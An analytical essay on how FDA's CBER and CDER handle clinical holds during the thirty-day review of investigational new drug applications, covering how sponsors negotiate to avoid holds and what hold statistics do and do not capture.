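Two business days give the director little time for an independent check, especially if the problem is new to them. CBER partly addresses this by having the team alert the director earlier when an issue is complex, for example by copying them on emails. Still, the director presumably follows the team's recommendation in most cases, so the reviewers and branch chiefs would be making the important judgments.

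If there is no hold, CBER's timetable has it call the company by Day 30 to say that it may proceed, and send a letter within 30 days after that. The company does not legally need either to proceed. If there is a hold, CBER must phone, email or fax the company by Day 30 and briefly explain why. When it uses email or fax, it makes sure the company acknowledges the message.

The hold letter that follows gives the specific reasons for the hold and the steps the company should take, and it lists any unrelated comments separately. For complicated problems, CBER may offer a call about the letter. The company can ask what a deficiency means on that call, but can't present new data.

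### How CDER's procedure differs

CDER, which would review the gout tablet, follows its own manual. The relevant chapter, FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), has the same basic sequence of review, discussion, recommendation and decision by the division director, but differs in several details.

| | CBER | CDER |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's role in raising a potential hold issue | Branch chief must agree beforehand, but need not join the discussion if the IND is new | A manager at team leader level or higher must take part in the discussion |
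| Target date for questions | Day 21, as resources allow | None in the manual, beyond raising issues before Day 30 |
| Recommendation to the director | At least two business days before the deadline | No separate deadline in the manual |
| Notifying a company of a hold on a new IND | Project manager, with reviewers as appropriate | Division director joins the call if CDER gives the news by telephone |
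| Defects in a supplier's confidential file | Detailed steps | Not covered in the manual |

CDER's rule about managers helps sponsors more directly, because the company can argue its case to someone senior enough to change the team's position. At CBER, it may be talking to a reviewer whose branch chief approved the concern days earlier and is not on the call. CBER's rules on timing are better for sponsors, since CDER's manual would let a reviewer raise a serious problem on Day 28 without missing any target. The manuals alone do not show which center's reviewers actually ask questions earlier.

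CDER also gives more explicit instructions than CBER on internal disagreement. A team leader who disagrees with a reviewer's recommendation should file a separate review explaining why, and the director receives both views. CBER requires a supervisor to sign off on each review memo and handles scientific disagreements under a separate procedure, dated 2009 in the center's public index, FDA's *Biologics Procedures (SOPPs)*.

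Under CDER's manual, reviewers at the IND stage should generally not raise deficiencies that matter only for a marketing application. For example, a company that wants to give 40 volunteers a tablet for 14 days should not face a hold for not yet having proved that the tablet will keep for two years on a pharmacy shelf.

### Defects in a supplier's confidential file

A company often depends on a supplier that will not reveal how it makes its product. The supplier can send the details to FDA in a confidential master file, which covers such things as facilities, processes and raw materials. FDA's *SOPP 8301* explains that this lets a manufacturer disclose its methods to the agency while protecting them from a business partner. The supplier also signs a letter of authorization, which lets FDA use the master file to support the company's IND but does not let the company read the file.

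This works well until a reviewer finds a defect in the master file. The company is responsible for the trial and faces the hold, but FDA may not tell it exactly what is wrong. Much of CBER's January 2026 revision deals with this problem, as Eglovitch reported in *CBER updates two guides for staff on reviewing INDs* (2026). The procedure now works as follows:

1. FDA sends the supplier a letter that sets out the deficiency in full.
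2. FDA tells the company that the master file does not adequately support its IND. It may name the general subject, such as "viral safety testing", but none of the confidential details.
3. FDA advises the two to talk to each other directly as soon as possible.
4. The supplier sends the missing information to FDA as an amendment to the master file, and gives the company a signed and dated letter confirming that it has done so.
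5. The company adds that letter to its IND.

FDA may not tell the company what is in the supplier's master file or tell the supplier what is in the company's IND. For example, FDA might tell the supplier that its purity data are inadequate, but not that the company plans to inject the product into the spine, where a smaller amount of contamination can do harm. Reviewers normally write separate memos on the master file and the IND so that releasing one memo later does not reveal what is in the other.

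The sponsor can ask the supplier what is wrong, and a good supply contract would presumably oblige the supplier to answer. But three parties, rather than the usual two, then have to exchange information within a week or so. The supplier may also feel less urgency, since it may sell the same vector to other customers and a hold on one small trial does it little harm. Even if FDA fulfills its duty to discuss the matter with the sponsor, the sponsor may have almost nothing to discuss.

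### What goes on record

SOPP 8217 requires CBER staff to record all communications, including telephone calls and other informal ones, and put them in the application's administrative file. The file should therefore contain every information request and reply. The steps for the internal meeting do not mention separate minutes, although the project manager is responsible for recording the team's communications.

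The company sees what FDA sends it, but not the reviewers' memos or the emails in which the director reaches a decision. Outsiders see none of this unless the company publishes it or FDA releases it. Anyone who wants material submitted to CBER, even a company that wants a copy of its own submission, must file a freedom of information request. FDA withholds trade secrets and patients' private information.

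A hold is easier to trace than a problem that the company fixed in time to avoid one. On the day CBER notifies the company of a hold, the project manager enters a code that changes the application's status from "Pending" to "Hold", and staff later record the reason. When the company fixes a problem before a hold, the emails and memos stay in the file but the status never changes to "Hold", so someone would have to read the files to count these cases.

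### The gene therapy application, day by day

In this example, the company's IND has two defects. The protocol allows doctors to treat the second patient one week after the first, although liver damage from this kind of vector may take several weeks to appear. The company can correct that by changing the schedule. The other defect is in the supplier's master file. The supplier grows the vector in cells that it has not finished testing for contaminating viruses, and the remaining tests will take eight weeks. The reviewers raise both problems three days ahead of CBER's target.

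| Day | What happens | Record and who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Fri, March 5) | CBER receives the IND. | Date of receipt, which FDA confirms to the company by letter |
| 4 (Mon, March 8) | The project manager checks the forms, finds the supplier's letter of authorization and sends the reviewers a schedule. | Review plan, for FDA staff only |
| 14 (Thu, March 18) | The clinical reviewer questions the one-week gap. The manufacturing reviewer finds the unfinished virus tests. | Notes for separate memos on the IND and master file, for FDA staff only |
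| 15 (Fri, March 19) | The two reviewers meet with their branch chiefs and the project manager. The chiefs agree that both defects could justify a hold. | Internal emails, for FDA staff only |
| 18 (Mon, March 22) | FDA asks the company to reconsider the gap by Friday. It also tells the company that the master file is inadequate on viral safety, and sends the supplier the details. | Request to the company and letter to the supplier; neither sees what FDA sent to the other |
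| 20 (Wed, March 24) | The company calls the supplier and learns that the tests need eight more weeks. | The two companies' own notes, which FDA does not see unless they send them |
| 22 (Fri, March 26) | The company submits a new protocol with six weeks between the first patients. It reports that the virus tests will be late. | Amendment to the IND, for the company and FDA |
| 25 (Mon, March 29) | The clinical reviewer accepts the new schedule. The manufacturing reviewer still recommends a hold. | Review memos, for FDA staff only |
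| 27 (Wed, March 31) | The project manager sends the recommendation and reasons to the division director. | Internal email, for FDA staff only |
| 28 (Thu, April 1) | The director decides on a full hold because of the virus tests. | Internal email, for FDA staff only |
| 29 (Fri, April 2) | FDA notifies the company, one day early because Day 30 is a Saturday. | Hold notice, for the company and FDA; status changes from "Pending" to "Hold" |
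| By Fri, April 30 | FDA sends the hold letter, which gives viral safety as the reason but leaves out the supplier's confidential details. | Letter, for the company and FDA; no mention of the one-week gap, which the company has already fixed |

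## How a sponsor answers a threatened hold

When FDA tells a sponsor that something in its IND could justify a hold, the sponsor usually has only days to answer. It can send missing data, change the protocol, argue that the reviewers are wrong, drop the part they object to, withdraw the application, or let FDA order the hold.

Most sponsors probably face some version of this choice. Senderowicz (2010), in *Information Needed to Conduct First-in-Human Oncology Trials in the United States*, wrote that more than 90% of INDs have issues to solve before the trial can start. The figure is one person's impression from working as a medical reviewer in FDA's oncology drug division, and some of the issues were surely small.

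### Advice that the same office can turn into an order

A reviewer's comments are advisory under section 312.41(c) of the Code of Federal Regulations. If FDA has not imposed a hold, a sponsor could ignore all of them and start dosing after Day 30 without breaking any rule.

Reviewers distinguish requirements from recommendations in their comments to sponsors. According to Senderowicz, the oncology division faxed sponsors "deficiencies," which were requirements, and "comments," which were recommendations. The protocol could not go ahead as written unless the sponsor dealt with the deficiencies by Day 30. The sponsor also had to answer the comments but could decline to follow them. Tydings (2024), an FDA oncologist, gave sponsors much the same advice in *CDER's Clinical Consideration for First-in-Human Trials*, saying that they "must address" hold comments and "think about" the others.

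This doesn't really contradict the regulation. A hold comment is advice, along with a warning that the division will probably order a binding hold if the problem remains on Day 30. CDER's division directors cannot delegate the power to issue that order, but they act on the recommendation of the team that sent the comment, so the sponsor has good reason to believe the warning.

The strength of a threatened hold depends on FDA's legal grounds for imposing it. FDA cannot hold a Phase 1 trial just because it would reveal little about the drug, so a sponsor can fairly safely decline a suggestion to measure whether the drug works. Refusing extra blood tests is much harder, because the grounds of "unreasonable and significant risk" and insufficient information are broad enough to cover most safety requests.

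A sponsor that thinks an FDA request is unjustified has few ways to contest it before the thirty-day review ends. Under section 312.48, the sponsor can ask to meet with the reviewers' managers and suggest that FDA consult outside experts, but the section sets no deadline for the meeting. Section 312.42(f) lets a sponsor ask FDA to reconsider a hold only after FDA has imposed one, so it doesn't help a sponsor that agrees to the request on Day 25 to avoid a hold.

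### The six answers

| Answer | When it makes sense | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Send missing data | The data already exist, or take only a few days to get | An amendment to the IND, with the trial plan unchanged |
| Change the protocol | A different plan would remove the risk | FDA's request and a revised protocol |
| Argue the science | The sponsor has evidence that the reviewers missed or misread | Emails and notes of calls; if the sponsor wins, no change to the trial |
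| Drop the disputed part | The rest of the trial is worth running alone | A shorter protocol |
| Withdraw the IND | The fix takes months and a hold would do extra damage | A withdrawn application and no hold |
| Accept the hold | The fix takes months anyway, or the sponsor wants FDA's reasons in writing | A hold order, a hold letter and often a public announcement |

### Changing the protocol

Senderowicz lists the starting dose, the size of the dose increases, the choice of patients, the definition of an unacceptable side effect and the monitoring plan as the most contentious parts of a cancer protocol. An example in the article shows how a disagreement over the starting dose can arise. In rats, 30 milligrams of a drug per kilogram severely poisons one animal in ten. That equals 180 milligrams per square meter of body surface, and a tenth of that, 18, is a safe first dose for people. In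 dogs, the highest dose without severe harm is 12 milligrams per kilogram, or 240 per square meter, and a sixth of that gives a first dose of 40. The sponsor would normally start at the lower dose, 18 milligrams per square meter.

Suppose the sponsor files with a starting dose of 40 instead, because rats break the drug down unusually fast and dogs may be the better guide. Senderowicz treats that as a legitimate reason, but the evidence for it may not convince the FDA toxicologist. If the sponsor agrees to start at 18 and doubles the dose each time, the second group will get 36, so the concession adds about one dose group. Tydings advises watching patients for at least a month, or one treatment cycle, for side effects that would limit the dose, so the delay is around a month.

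Smaller dose increases make a trial longer. Doubling is acceptable in many cancer trials, but Senderowicz warns against it when harm rises steeply with the dose or when the damage seen in animals is irreversible. Going from 18 to about 140 takes three doublings or five increases of 50%. At a month per dose group, the smaller increases add two months.

Other changes hardly delay the trial. Tydings calls the lack of stopping criteria a common fault and gives a sample rule that halts the study after one death or two life-threatening reactions. A sponsor can add electrocardiograms if the drug might disturb the heart's rhythm. If an immune therapy could cause delayed reactions, the sponsor can record side effects for 90 days after the last dose instead of 30.

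Companies seldom publish the changes they made to avoid a hold, so the clearest examples come from holds that FDA ordered. Denali Therapeutics filed an IND in October 2025 for a treatment for Pompe disease, an inherited muscle disorder. FDA imposed a hold because mice had shown hypersensitivity reactions. According to BioSpace's *FDA Pauses Denali's Pompe Plans Due to Preclinical Safety Signals*, the agency asked for a lower starting dose but no new animal studies, and the company was also revising its entry criteria, stopping rules and safety monitoring. Denali later announced that FDA had lifted the hold, and a February 5 release (Denali Therapeutics, 2026) described the trial as ongoing. The hold therefore lasted a little over three months at most.

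Denali could make all of those changes by rewriting the protocol, so it is a bit surprising that the two sides did not settle the matter in the first thirty days. Perhaps FDA asked for the changes late, or Denali first defended its original dose. A sponsor and FDA may fail to resolve a problem informally even when it is easy to fix.

Giving way can also take far more work in a later trial. The Swedish company Alligator had to gather data on a lower dose of its pancreatic cancer drug after FDA disagreed with the dose it had chosen. An employee quoted in Clinical Trials Arena's *Proactive strategy needed to ensure Project Optimus compliance* said it was almost like starting a new trial.

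### Arguing the science

A sponsor with good evidence has a real chance of changing the reviewers' minds when a disagreement has no obvious right answer. For example, the usual calculation of a starting dose from animal toxicity may not work for cancer drugs that activate the immune system, so sponsors often use a mathematical model of how the body clears the drug instead.

In *Pharmacokinetic Models for First-in-Human (FIH) Dose Selection of Immune-Activating Products in Oncology* (2023), the FDA toxicologist Saber tested a simple pharmacokinetic model on products that already had human data. When Saber scaled doses up from monkeys, one common set of assumptions about body weight and clearance gave starting doses about 50% higher than a more cautious set.

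The choice of laboratory test mattered too. For antibodies that bind immune cells to cancer cells, 43% of the model's starting doses were classed as unsafe because they were above a dose people had tolerated or less than threefold below it. Most of these came from averaging laboratory results without checking whether each test was relevant and sensitive enough. With well-chosen tests and the cautious assumptions, the starting dose was safe for every product of this type. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that a sponsor can usefully explain why its test is the right one, and that a reviewer can usefully ask for the cautious assumptions, which cut the dose by about a third.

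Senderowicz says that if reviewers remain unconvinced, the division generally holds an emergency call with the sponsor before Day 30. A sponsor can combine an argument with a partial concession, but this works only if the concession addresses the reviewers' concern. FDA's *IND 110513 MJP2 Type A Meeting Minutes* (2023) describe a dispute over a trial of smoked cannabis that was already on partial hold. In November 2021 the sponsor offered to cut the maximum daily amount of cannabis from 3 grams to 2. The cannabis was 25% THC, its main psychoactive ingredient, so a participant could still have taken 500 milligrams of THC a day. FDA found too little information to judge whether that was safe and kept the partial hold. Lowering the dose also could not resolve FDA's objection to smoking as a way of giving the drug.

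### Dropping the disputed part

The gout company planned to give single doses first and then daily doses for 14 days. If FDA found a flaw in the animal study that supports the daily doses, the company could delete them from the protocol and give only the single doses.

A partial hold on the daily doses would protect the volunteers in the same way as voluntarily dropping those doses, but it would leave a different record and give FDA more control. Under a partial hold, the company needs FDA's permission before it starts daily dosing. If the company has dropped daily dosing voluntarily, it can later submit a new protocol and begin once the ethics committee approves, unless FDA intervenes.

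FDA (1998) told CDER staff that an alternative protocol agreed within the first thirty days was not a hold, provided the agency had not made further studies wait for its review or approval. FDA's *Submitting and Reviewing Complete Responses to Clinical Holds* (2000) similarly does not count a request for information as a hold if the sponsor may start without waiting for FDA's authorization. CDER's current manual no longer spells this out, but Tydings describes an outcome that fits the old rule, in which the trial may proceed once the sponsor has formally submitted agreed documents, such as a revised protocol. Two trials can therefore end up with the same doses and safeguards even though only one has a partial hold on its record.

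### Withdrawing before Day 30

A sponsor that can't fix the problem in time can withdraw the application, do the missing work and file again. Tydings lists "Sponsor withdraws" alongside partial and full holds as a possible result of a review, so FDA reviewers evidently see it happen.

The regulations barely address withdrawal during the thirty-day review. Section 312.38 lets a sponsor withdraw an IND at any time "without prejudice", but mentions only an IND that is already in effect. A sponsor that withdraws for a safety reason must also tell FDA, the investigators and the ethics committees why. It is unclear from the wording whether that duty covers an application withdrawn on Day 28, before anyone has received the drug.

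If a sponsor withdraws its IND and files a new one, the trial can start after thirty days unless FDA imposes a hold, whereas a hold on the original IND would last until FDA lifted it. However, the sponsor doesn't get a hold letter, and may have only an email and its notes of a call to work from. FDA also reviews the whole application again, so it may find new problems.

There seems to be no well-documented public case of a named company withdrawing its first IND to avoid a hold. Public cases would probably be scarce even if withdrawals were common, because section 312.130 generally bars FDA from revealing that an IND exists until the sponsor has made it public, and a company has little reason to announce a failed filing.

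### Accepting the hold

When a manufacturing problem is slow to fix, a hold may add little to the time the repair would have taken anyway. In June 2023, FDA put a cell therapy for leukemia from Hemogenyx Pharmaceuticals on hold because of a splicing fault in the virus used to make it, which no change to the protocol in the first thirty days would have repaired. By September the agency had agreed to the company's plan for fixing the fault, and CGTLive (2024) reported in January that the company had submitted its full response.

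A hold also does less harm to a sponsor if the trial can continue in another country. When FDA imposed a partial hold on PepGen's Phase 2 trial in myotonic dystrophy, sites abroad continued the trial and raised the dose, according to BioSpace's *PepGen’s Mid-Stage Myotonic Dystrophy Study Hit With ‘Surprise’ Pause*.

But a hold can do more than delay a trial. Goodwin's *Clinical Holds*, a law firm's advice to companies, warns that a company may have to disclose a hold to investors and commercial partners, and may need to stop some employees from trading its shares. A company that is selling shares or negotiating a merger will probably have to tell the underwriters or the other company. For a small firm about to run out of money, these disclosures could do more harm than the delay.

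### A simple rule for giving way

Suppose a sponsor cares only about time. It should make the change FDA wants if

*delay from the change < probability of a hold × length of the hold*

Suppose a hold would last 111 days and, for illustration, that there is an 80% chance FDA will order one if the sponsor refuses its requested changes. The expected delay from refusing is 0.8 × 111, or about 89 days. If FDA wants longer gaps between patients, and these would add 20 days to the trial, the sponsor should agree. It should also agree to the two extra months of smaller dose increases, because that delay is still shorter than 89 days.

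A 20-day change is worth making even if the threatened hold is unlikely, as long as the chance of a hold is above 18% (20 ÷ 111).

The 111-day figure is the median for holds that FDA lifted within a year, which were about half of the clinical holds in one study. The other half lasted longer, so the typical hold in that study was closer to a year. If a hold would last 365 days, the sponsor should accept a 20-day change when the chance of a hold is above about 5%.

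A sponsor that refuses a change and then gets a hold will often have to make the change anyway, which the rule also leaves out. Counting that change, the expected delay from refusing is 0.8 × (111 + 20), or about 105 days, which strengthens the case for giving way.

The choice is different when the fix is slow. Suppose FDA wants a new animal study that takes 180 days, and reviewing it takes another thirty. If the sponsor withdraws, does the study and files again, it loses 210 days. If it argues until Day 30, it has a 20% chance of losing no time and an 80% chance of a hold that lasts the same 210 days, for an expected delay of 168. On time alone, the sponsor should argue, and it should withdraw only if the publicity or other harm from a hold outweighs the 42 days it expects to save.

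So even apart from the shortness of the review, sponsors have a reason to let slow problems become holds. Manufacturing faults are often slow to repair, and NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* cites FDA research in which product quality was the most common reason for holds, ahead of clinical and toxicology concerns. This fits the pattern but is weak evidence for it, because product quality would also come first if manufacturing faults were simply more common than other problems.

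Sponsors also agree to changes for reasons unrelated to a hold. A death in the first dose group could end the drug's development, so a company that agrees with the reviewer may change its protocol even if it is certain FDA would never stop the trial. From the outside, this looks the same as yielding to a threat. The rule also ignores whether a change is useful. A sponsor that cares only about time will accept a pointless 20-day change as readily as one that saves a life.

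### Bargaining under a threat

Lawyers have studied similar bargaining in divorce, where most couples settle without a trial. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Mnookin and Kornhauser, 1979) argues that the law still shapes these settlements, because each spouse knows roughly what a court would award and won't accept much less. Attitudes to risk and the cost of going to court also affect the terms.

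Applied to INDs, this idea explains how the rules on holds can change trials that are never put on hold. If FDA narrowed the grounds for a hold, sponsors would presumably concede less in their emails and calls, even if the number of holds stayed the same. It also suggests that two companies whose INDs have the same flaw may settle differently, because a company with six months of cash left can't risk a hold and will concede sooner.

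The comparison is imperfect because a judge is independent of both spouses, whereas the FDA division that negotiates with the sponsor also orders the hold. FDA is also not supposed to bargain for a better deal. A reviewer who thinks a dose is dangerous should not accept a slightly less dangerous one in return for a concession elsewhere.

*Agency Threats* (Wu 2011) is closer to FDA's position because it deals with regulators who warn companies of action instead of making a formal rule. Wu defends the practice when an industry is changing fast, because a rule written too early may lock in a mistake, while an agency can easily revise a warning. This argument is a reasonable defense of informal talks about a new kind of gene therapy, where nobody yet knows how long to wait between patients.

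But Wu is mainly concerned with threats that take the place of rules for a whole industry. FDA's power to order holds already rests on a 1987 rule, and a reviewer's email concerns one trial, with a decision due within days. A hold on that trial would not bind other companies. Wu's argument therefore supports flexible safety standards better than it supports settling a particular case by email instead of by order. Critics also object to regulation by threat in general.

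Carpenter's history of FDA drug regulation, *Reputation and Power* (2010), offers a possible explanation for the 80%. Carpenter argues that much of the agency's power rests on its reputation among companies, doctors, scientists and politicians. A sponsor that believes FDA will stop a doubtful trial gives way without a hold. FDA has reason to maintain that belief, since a preventable death in a trial it had allowed would damage its standing.

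Reputation also gives a sponsor more reason not to refuse than the simple rule implies. A company with several drugs will meet the same division again, perhaps when it applies to sell one of them, and may not want to be known as difficult over a matter of 20 days. The theory fits less well for a university doctor who files one IND and never returns. It is also hard to test, because a strong FDA reputation could explain either few holds, if sponsors give way early, or many, if officials are anxious to protect it.

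## Estimating the influence that hold counts miss

A counting rule is one reason FDA's hold statistics leave out sponsors that accept the agency's changes within the thirty-day review. FDA's *Issuance of and Response to Clinical Hold Letters* (1999) gave CBER staff the same rule that CDER had: an IND "will not be considered to have been on clinical hold" if the two sides agree on an alternative protocol within thirty days and further studies need not wait for FDA.

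Small differences in an agreement can therefore decide whether a hold exists. Suppose three companies each plan 14 days of dosing, and FDA thinks their animal data support only seven:

- Company A cuts the trial to seven days. It has no hold.
- Company B starts with seven days, then has to send FDA the results and wait for its agreement before going on to 14. It has a partial hold.
- Company C starts with seven days and has to look at the results itself before going on to 14. It has no hold.

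The volunteers at companies B and C may get the same doses. Whether a company has a hold on its record also depends on timing. If it fixes its protocol on Day 29, no hold is recorded. If it sends the same fix two days later, after FDA has telephoned to impose a hold, it gets a letter recording both the hold and its removal.

CBER later dropped the sentence about alternative protocols. FDA's *Administrative Processing of Clinical Holds for Investigational New Drug Applications* (2023) defines a hold only as an order that delays or suspends studies. The result is probably the same, since CBER still changes an application's status to "Hold" only when it notifies the sponsor of a hold.

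### What the count for one year shows

The most useful figures on first-time applications come from FDA researchers who searched CDER's internal database for fiscal 2013. The center received 1,410 initial INDs that year, about half from companies and the rest from academic and other research sponsors. It put 125 of them (8.9%) on hold within the first thirty days. The hold rate was 11.8% for rare diseases and 8.3% for other diseases.

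The researchers then read the hold letters and sorted the reasons by discipline.

| Reason for the hold | Only reason | Only reason or one of several |
|---|---|---|
| Product quality | 35 | 60 |
| Clinical | 34 | 67 |
| Animal toxicology | 17 | 39 |

The other 39 holds had more than one kind of reason. The study's summary ranks product quality first, but clinical problems are slightly higher in the right-hand column.

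Only 5 of the 67 holds with a clinical reason involved harm already seen in people. The other 62 usually involved a weak safeguard in the protocol, such as poor rules for choosing patients, recording side effects or stopping the drug. A company can often fix these flaws by rewriting a few pages, so their number among the holds is surprising. Either such flaws are very common and these were the ones left unfixed, or reviewers and sponsors often fail to settle even the easy ones. Some of these companies also had a manufacturing or toxicology problem, so fixing the protocol would not have prevented the hold.

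The researchers concluded that most programs are of good quality and that FDA's review does not substantially delay most of them. The figures support the second conclusion better than the first. An IND whose dangerous starting dose was replaced with a safer one on Day 27 would be counted among the 1,285 without a hold, just like one that had no problems when it arrived. The researchers read letters only for applications on hold, so they could not tell these two cases apart. They also tracked withdrawals only after a hold, so a company that withdrew on Day 28 to avoid one would not be counted as a failure.

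### The arithmetic of unseen holds

Let *r* be the share of potential holds that FDA and sponsors resolve informally. If all the others become orders, then

*hold rate = rate of potential holds × (1 − r)*

which gives

*rate of potential holds = hold rate ÷ (1 − r)*

The table applies this to CDER's 8.9%, with rounded counts.

| Share resolved informally (*r*) | Applications with a potential hold | Potential holds among 1,410 INDs | Resolved without an order |
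|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.9% | 125 | 0 |
| 50% | 17.8% | 250 | 125 |
| 75% | 35.6% | 500 | 375 |
| 90% | 89% | 1,250 | 1,125 |

An agency could issue the same 125 orders whether it objected to one application in eleven or to nearly all of them. The estimate also becomes more sensitive to *r* as *r* rises. Raising *r* from 50% to 75% doubles the number of potential holds, and raising it from 75% to 90% multiplies the number by two and a half. *r* cannot exceed about 91%, at which every application would have had a potential hold.

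There seems to be no published figure for *r*, but a few sources give some idea of it. FDA said in 2000 that discussion can resolve most potential holds, which suggests that *r* is above 50% and so informal resolutions outnumber holds. But FDA gave no count, and discussion may resolve fewer potential holds in a thirty-day review than it could in principle.

Data on cancer drugs allow a separate, rough check on *r*. *Is the FDA Pressing Pause on More Cancer Trials?* (2024) describes a 2020 FDA analysis of 956 products with INDs submitted from 2014 to 2017. FDA put 75 of them (7.8%) on hold. If 90% of these products had an issue to solve first, in line with Senderowicz's impression from a few years earlier, *r* would be 1 − (7.8 ÷ 90), or about 91%. Counting only the roughly two-thirds of holds that came before Phase 1 began would raise *r* to about 94%.

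That is probably too high. Many of the issues Senderowicz had in mind may have been ones over which no division director would have ordered a hold. There is also some evidence that informal talks leave easy problems unsolved. The shortest hold in the fiscal 2013 group lasted only 32 days, so at least one company satisfied FDA quickly once it had a hold. A value of *r* between 50% and 90% seems reasonable, but that gives estimates from 18% to 89% of applications.

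The formula also simplifies by counting each application once, as either resolved or held. The gene therapy company in the earlier example fixed the dosing interval between patients but still got a hold over its supplier's virus tests. The formula would count its application as held and leave out the safer dosing schedule.

The formula also assumes that nobody withdraws and that reviewers never change their minds. If half of potential holds are resolved informally and another 10% end in withdrawal, only 40% become hold orders. The rate of potential holds is then 8.9% ÷ 0.4, or about 22%, instead of 17.8%.

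Withdrawals may matter a lot for some products. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* covers the 739 INDs for plant-based drugs that FDA received through 2020. About a quarter were on hold or withdrawn at the end of their first thirty days, and the share was similar for cancer and other drugs. The analysis combines the two outcomes, so it doesn't show how much of the gap between that figure and CDER's 8.9% comes from withdrawals. Plant extracts are also hard to standardize, which could easily lead to more holds.

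### How much of this protects anyone

A large number of holds avoided through informal negotiation would not by itself show that FDA makes trials much safer. In the fiscal 2013 study, 22 of the 60 holds with a product quality reason involved a missing or inadequate certificate of analysis, the document that reports a batch's test results. Seven of the applications lacked most or all of the manufacturing section. If sponsors who get a hold make mistakes like these, many of the problems sponsors solve by email are presumably missing documents too.

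Wonnacott, Lavoie and colleagues (2008), in *Investigational new drugs submitted to the Food and Drug Administration*, reviewed hold letters for cell and gene therapies and found recurring deficiencies. They thought sponsors could avoid many of these deficiencies by using existing resources. If so, a good checklist might replace some of the work reviewers now do.

A missing document can still matter. If the company never tested the batch, FDA's request makes it run the test, which may reveal contamination. If the company tested the batch but forgot to attach the certificate, the request changes nothing for the volunteers. In both cases, the file would show the same request followed by the same kind of amendment.

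Some changes would have happened without FDA. The ethics committee might have noticed the missing stopping rule, or a doctor running the trial might have refused to dose two patients on the same day.

These points are reasons to discount the estimate, and a made-up example shows how large the discount could be. Suppose *r* is 75%, so that FDA and sponsors resolve potential holds informally in about 27% of applications. If half of those resolutions change what happens to participants, and sponsors would have made half of these changes anyway, then FDA has changed about 7% of trials through informal talks. If *r* is 50%, the figure is about 2%.

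But the discount also applies to formal holds, many of which are also about paperwork. Cutting 8.9% by the same three-quarters leaves about 2%, so at *r* = 75% informal influence would still be three times as large as formal influence. The true ratio is probably lower, because the problems a company can fix in a week likely include more trivial ones, while serious gaps in animal data tend to end in holds.

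### CBER's falling hold rate

Recent changes at CBER offer a chance to see whether early contact reduces holds. At a conference in 2024, Christopher Joneckis, CBER's associate director for review management, gave these hold rates for the center's INDs, according to RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024):

| Fiscal year | Hold rate |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 26% |
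| 2022 | 22% |
| 2023 | 13% |
| 2024, as of the third quarter | 8.4% |

Joneckis credited new procedures for holds, better outreach to sponsors, staff training and early advice through INTERACT meetings. An INTERACT meeting should reduce the number of flawed applications that arrive, while training and new procedures should help reviewers resolve more of the flaws they find, which raises *r*.

If the applications were no better in 2024 than in 2021, and all of the improvement came from discussion during the review, the share of potential holds that ended in an order would have had to fall by about two-thirds. If CBER had resolved no potential holds informally in 2021, it would have had to resolve 68% of them in 2024. If it had already resolved half, it would have had to resolve 84%. Such a change would be large for three years, though not impossible.

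The dates fit some parts of this account better than others. FDA launched INTERACT in 2018, three years before the 26% rate, although a company that sought advice in 2019 might not file until 2021 or later. The program also could have reached only a minority of sponsors. The two centers together granted about 75 INTERACT meetings a year in the period for which FDA gave figures, while CBER alone received about 195 new cell and gene therapy INDs a year, based on an FDA total that Outsourced Pharma (2024) quotes.

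The written procedures are even harder to fit to the decline. CBER added its Day 21 target in December 2023, when the hold rate had already fallen to 13% and about three-quarters of the decline had happened. CBER had revised its hold procedure in June 2022, just before the biggest drop, but the revision history describes that update only as bringing the document in line with current practice. Perhaps the staff changed how they worked before CBER updated the manual.

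Better applications seem likely to explain some of the decline in cell and gene therapy holds. In 2023 Peter Marks, then CBER's director, blamed the high number of these holds partly on inexperienced sponsors and on INDs that lacked key information, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023). If sponsors learned from earlier mistakes or hired people who had filed before, the hold rate would fall even if FDA did nothing new. This effect is hard to separate from FDA's influence, since sponsors learn partly from hold letters and FDA guidance.

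A change in the mix of products could reduce holds if fewer of CBER's applications were for risky products such as gene therapies. But according to FDA figures quoted in Outsourced Pharma, there were 126 holds among 585 new cell and gene therapy INDs from 2021 to 2023, or 21.5%, and CBER's overall hold rate averaged about 20% in fiscal 2021 to 2023. If cell and gene therapies had roughly the same hold rate as CBER's other products, a shift between the two groups would barely affect the total. The mix within each group could still have changed, for instance if more companies filed second or third versions of a familiar cell therapy.

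Laxer standards could explain some of the later decline in holds, but not its start. In March 2023, two members of Congress wrote to Marks that CBER seemed to be ordering holds over issues it could have discussed with sponsors. Reviewers under such pressure might let more doubtful trials through. By then, however, cell and gene therapy holds had already dropped from 147 in 2018 to 70 in 2022, according to FDA data that Pink Sheet obtained. One check would be whether trials that began in 2023 and 2024 had more safety problems than earlier ones, but there seem to be no published data on that.

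If reviewers warn sponsors earlier, more sponsors have time to withdraw before Day 30. The hold rate would then fall even though the same number of trials failed to start. CBER publishes hold rates without a count of withdrawals, so this explanation for a lower rate remains possible.

*The end of the pandemic backlog.* Marks also named workload as a cause of holds. In the same Pink Sheet article, Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, complained that FDA's questions arrive at the very end of the thirty days, and mentioned a suspicion that the agency uses them to buy time. An overworked reviewer on Day 29 may well prefer ordering a hold to allowing a trial they have not had time to check. If CBER ordered many such holds in 2021, the 26% was unusually high, and some of the later decline was a return to normal.

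The backlog explanation is partly an argument for early contact. In Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Cell-Gene Therapy Office Head Wants Sponsors To Seek Out Meetings*, Nicole Verdun, then head of the CBER office that reviews these therapies, said that some sponsors do not use their chances to talk to the agency, perhaps out of fear. By then the office was holding more meetings, after several years of scheduling difficulties. Holds were common when meetings were hard to get and became rarer as meetings recovered. But an agency that has time for meetings also has time to read applications properly, and either could have lowered the hold rate.

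CDER ordered 380 holds in fiscal 2022, 62% more than in 2018 and the most in 12 years, while CBER's numbers were falling. The decline at CBER therefore probably had a cause particular to CBER or its sponsors, rather than one that affected all of FDA or the whole industry. The comparison is loose because these are counts, not rates, and a center that receives more applications will normally order more holds.

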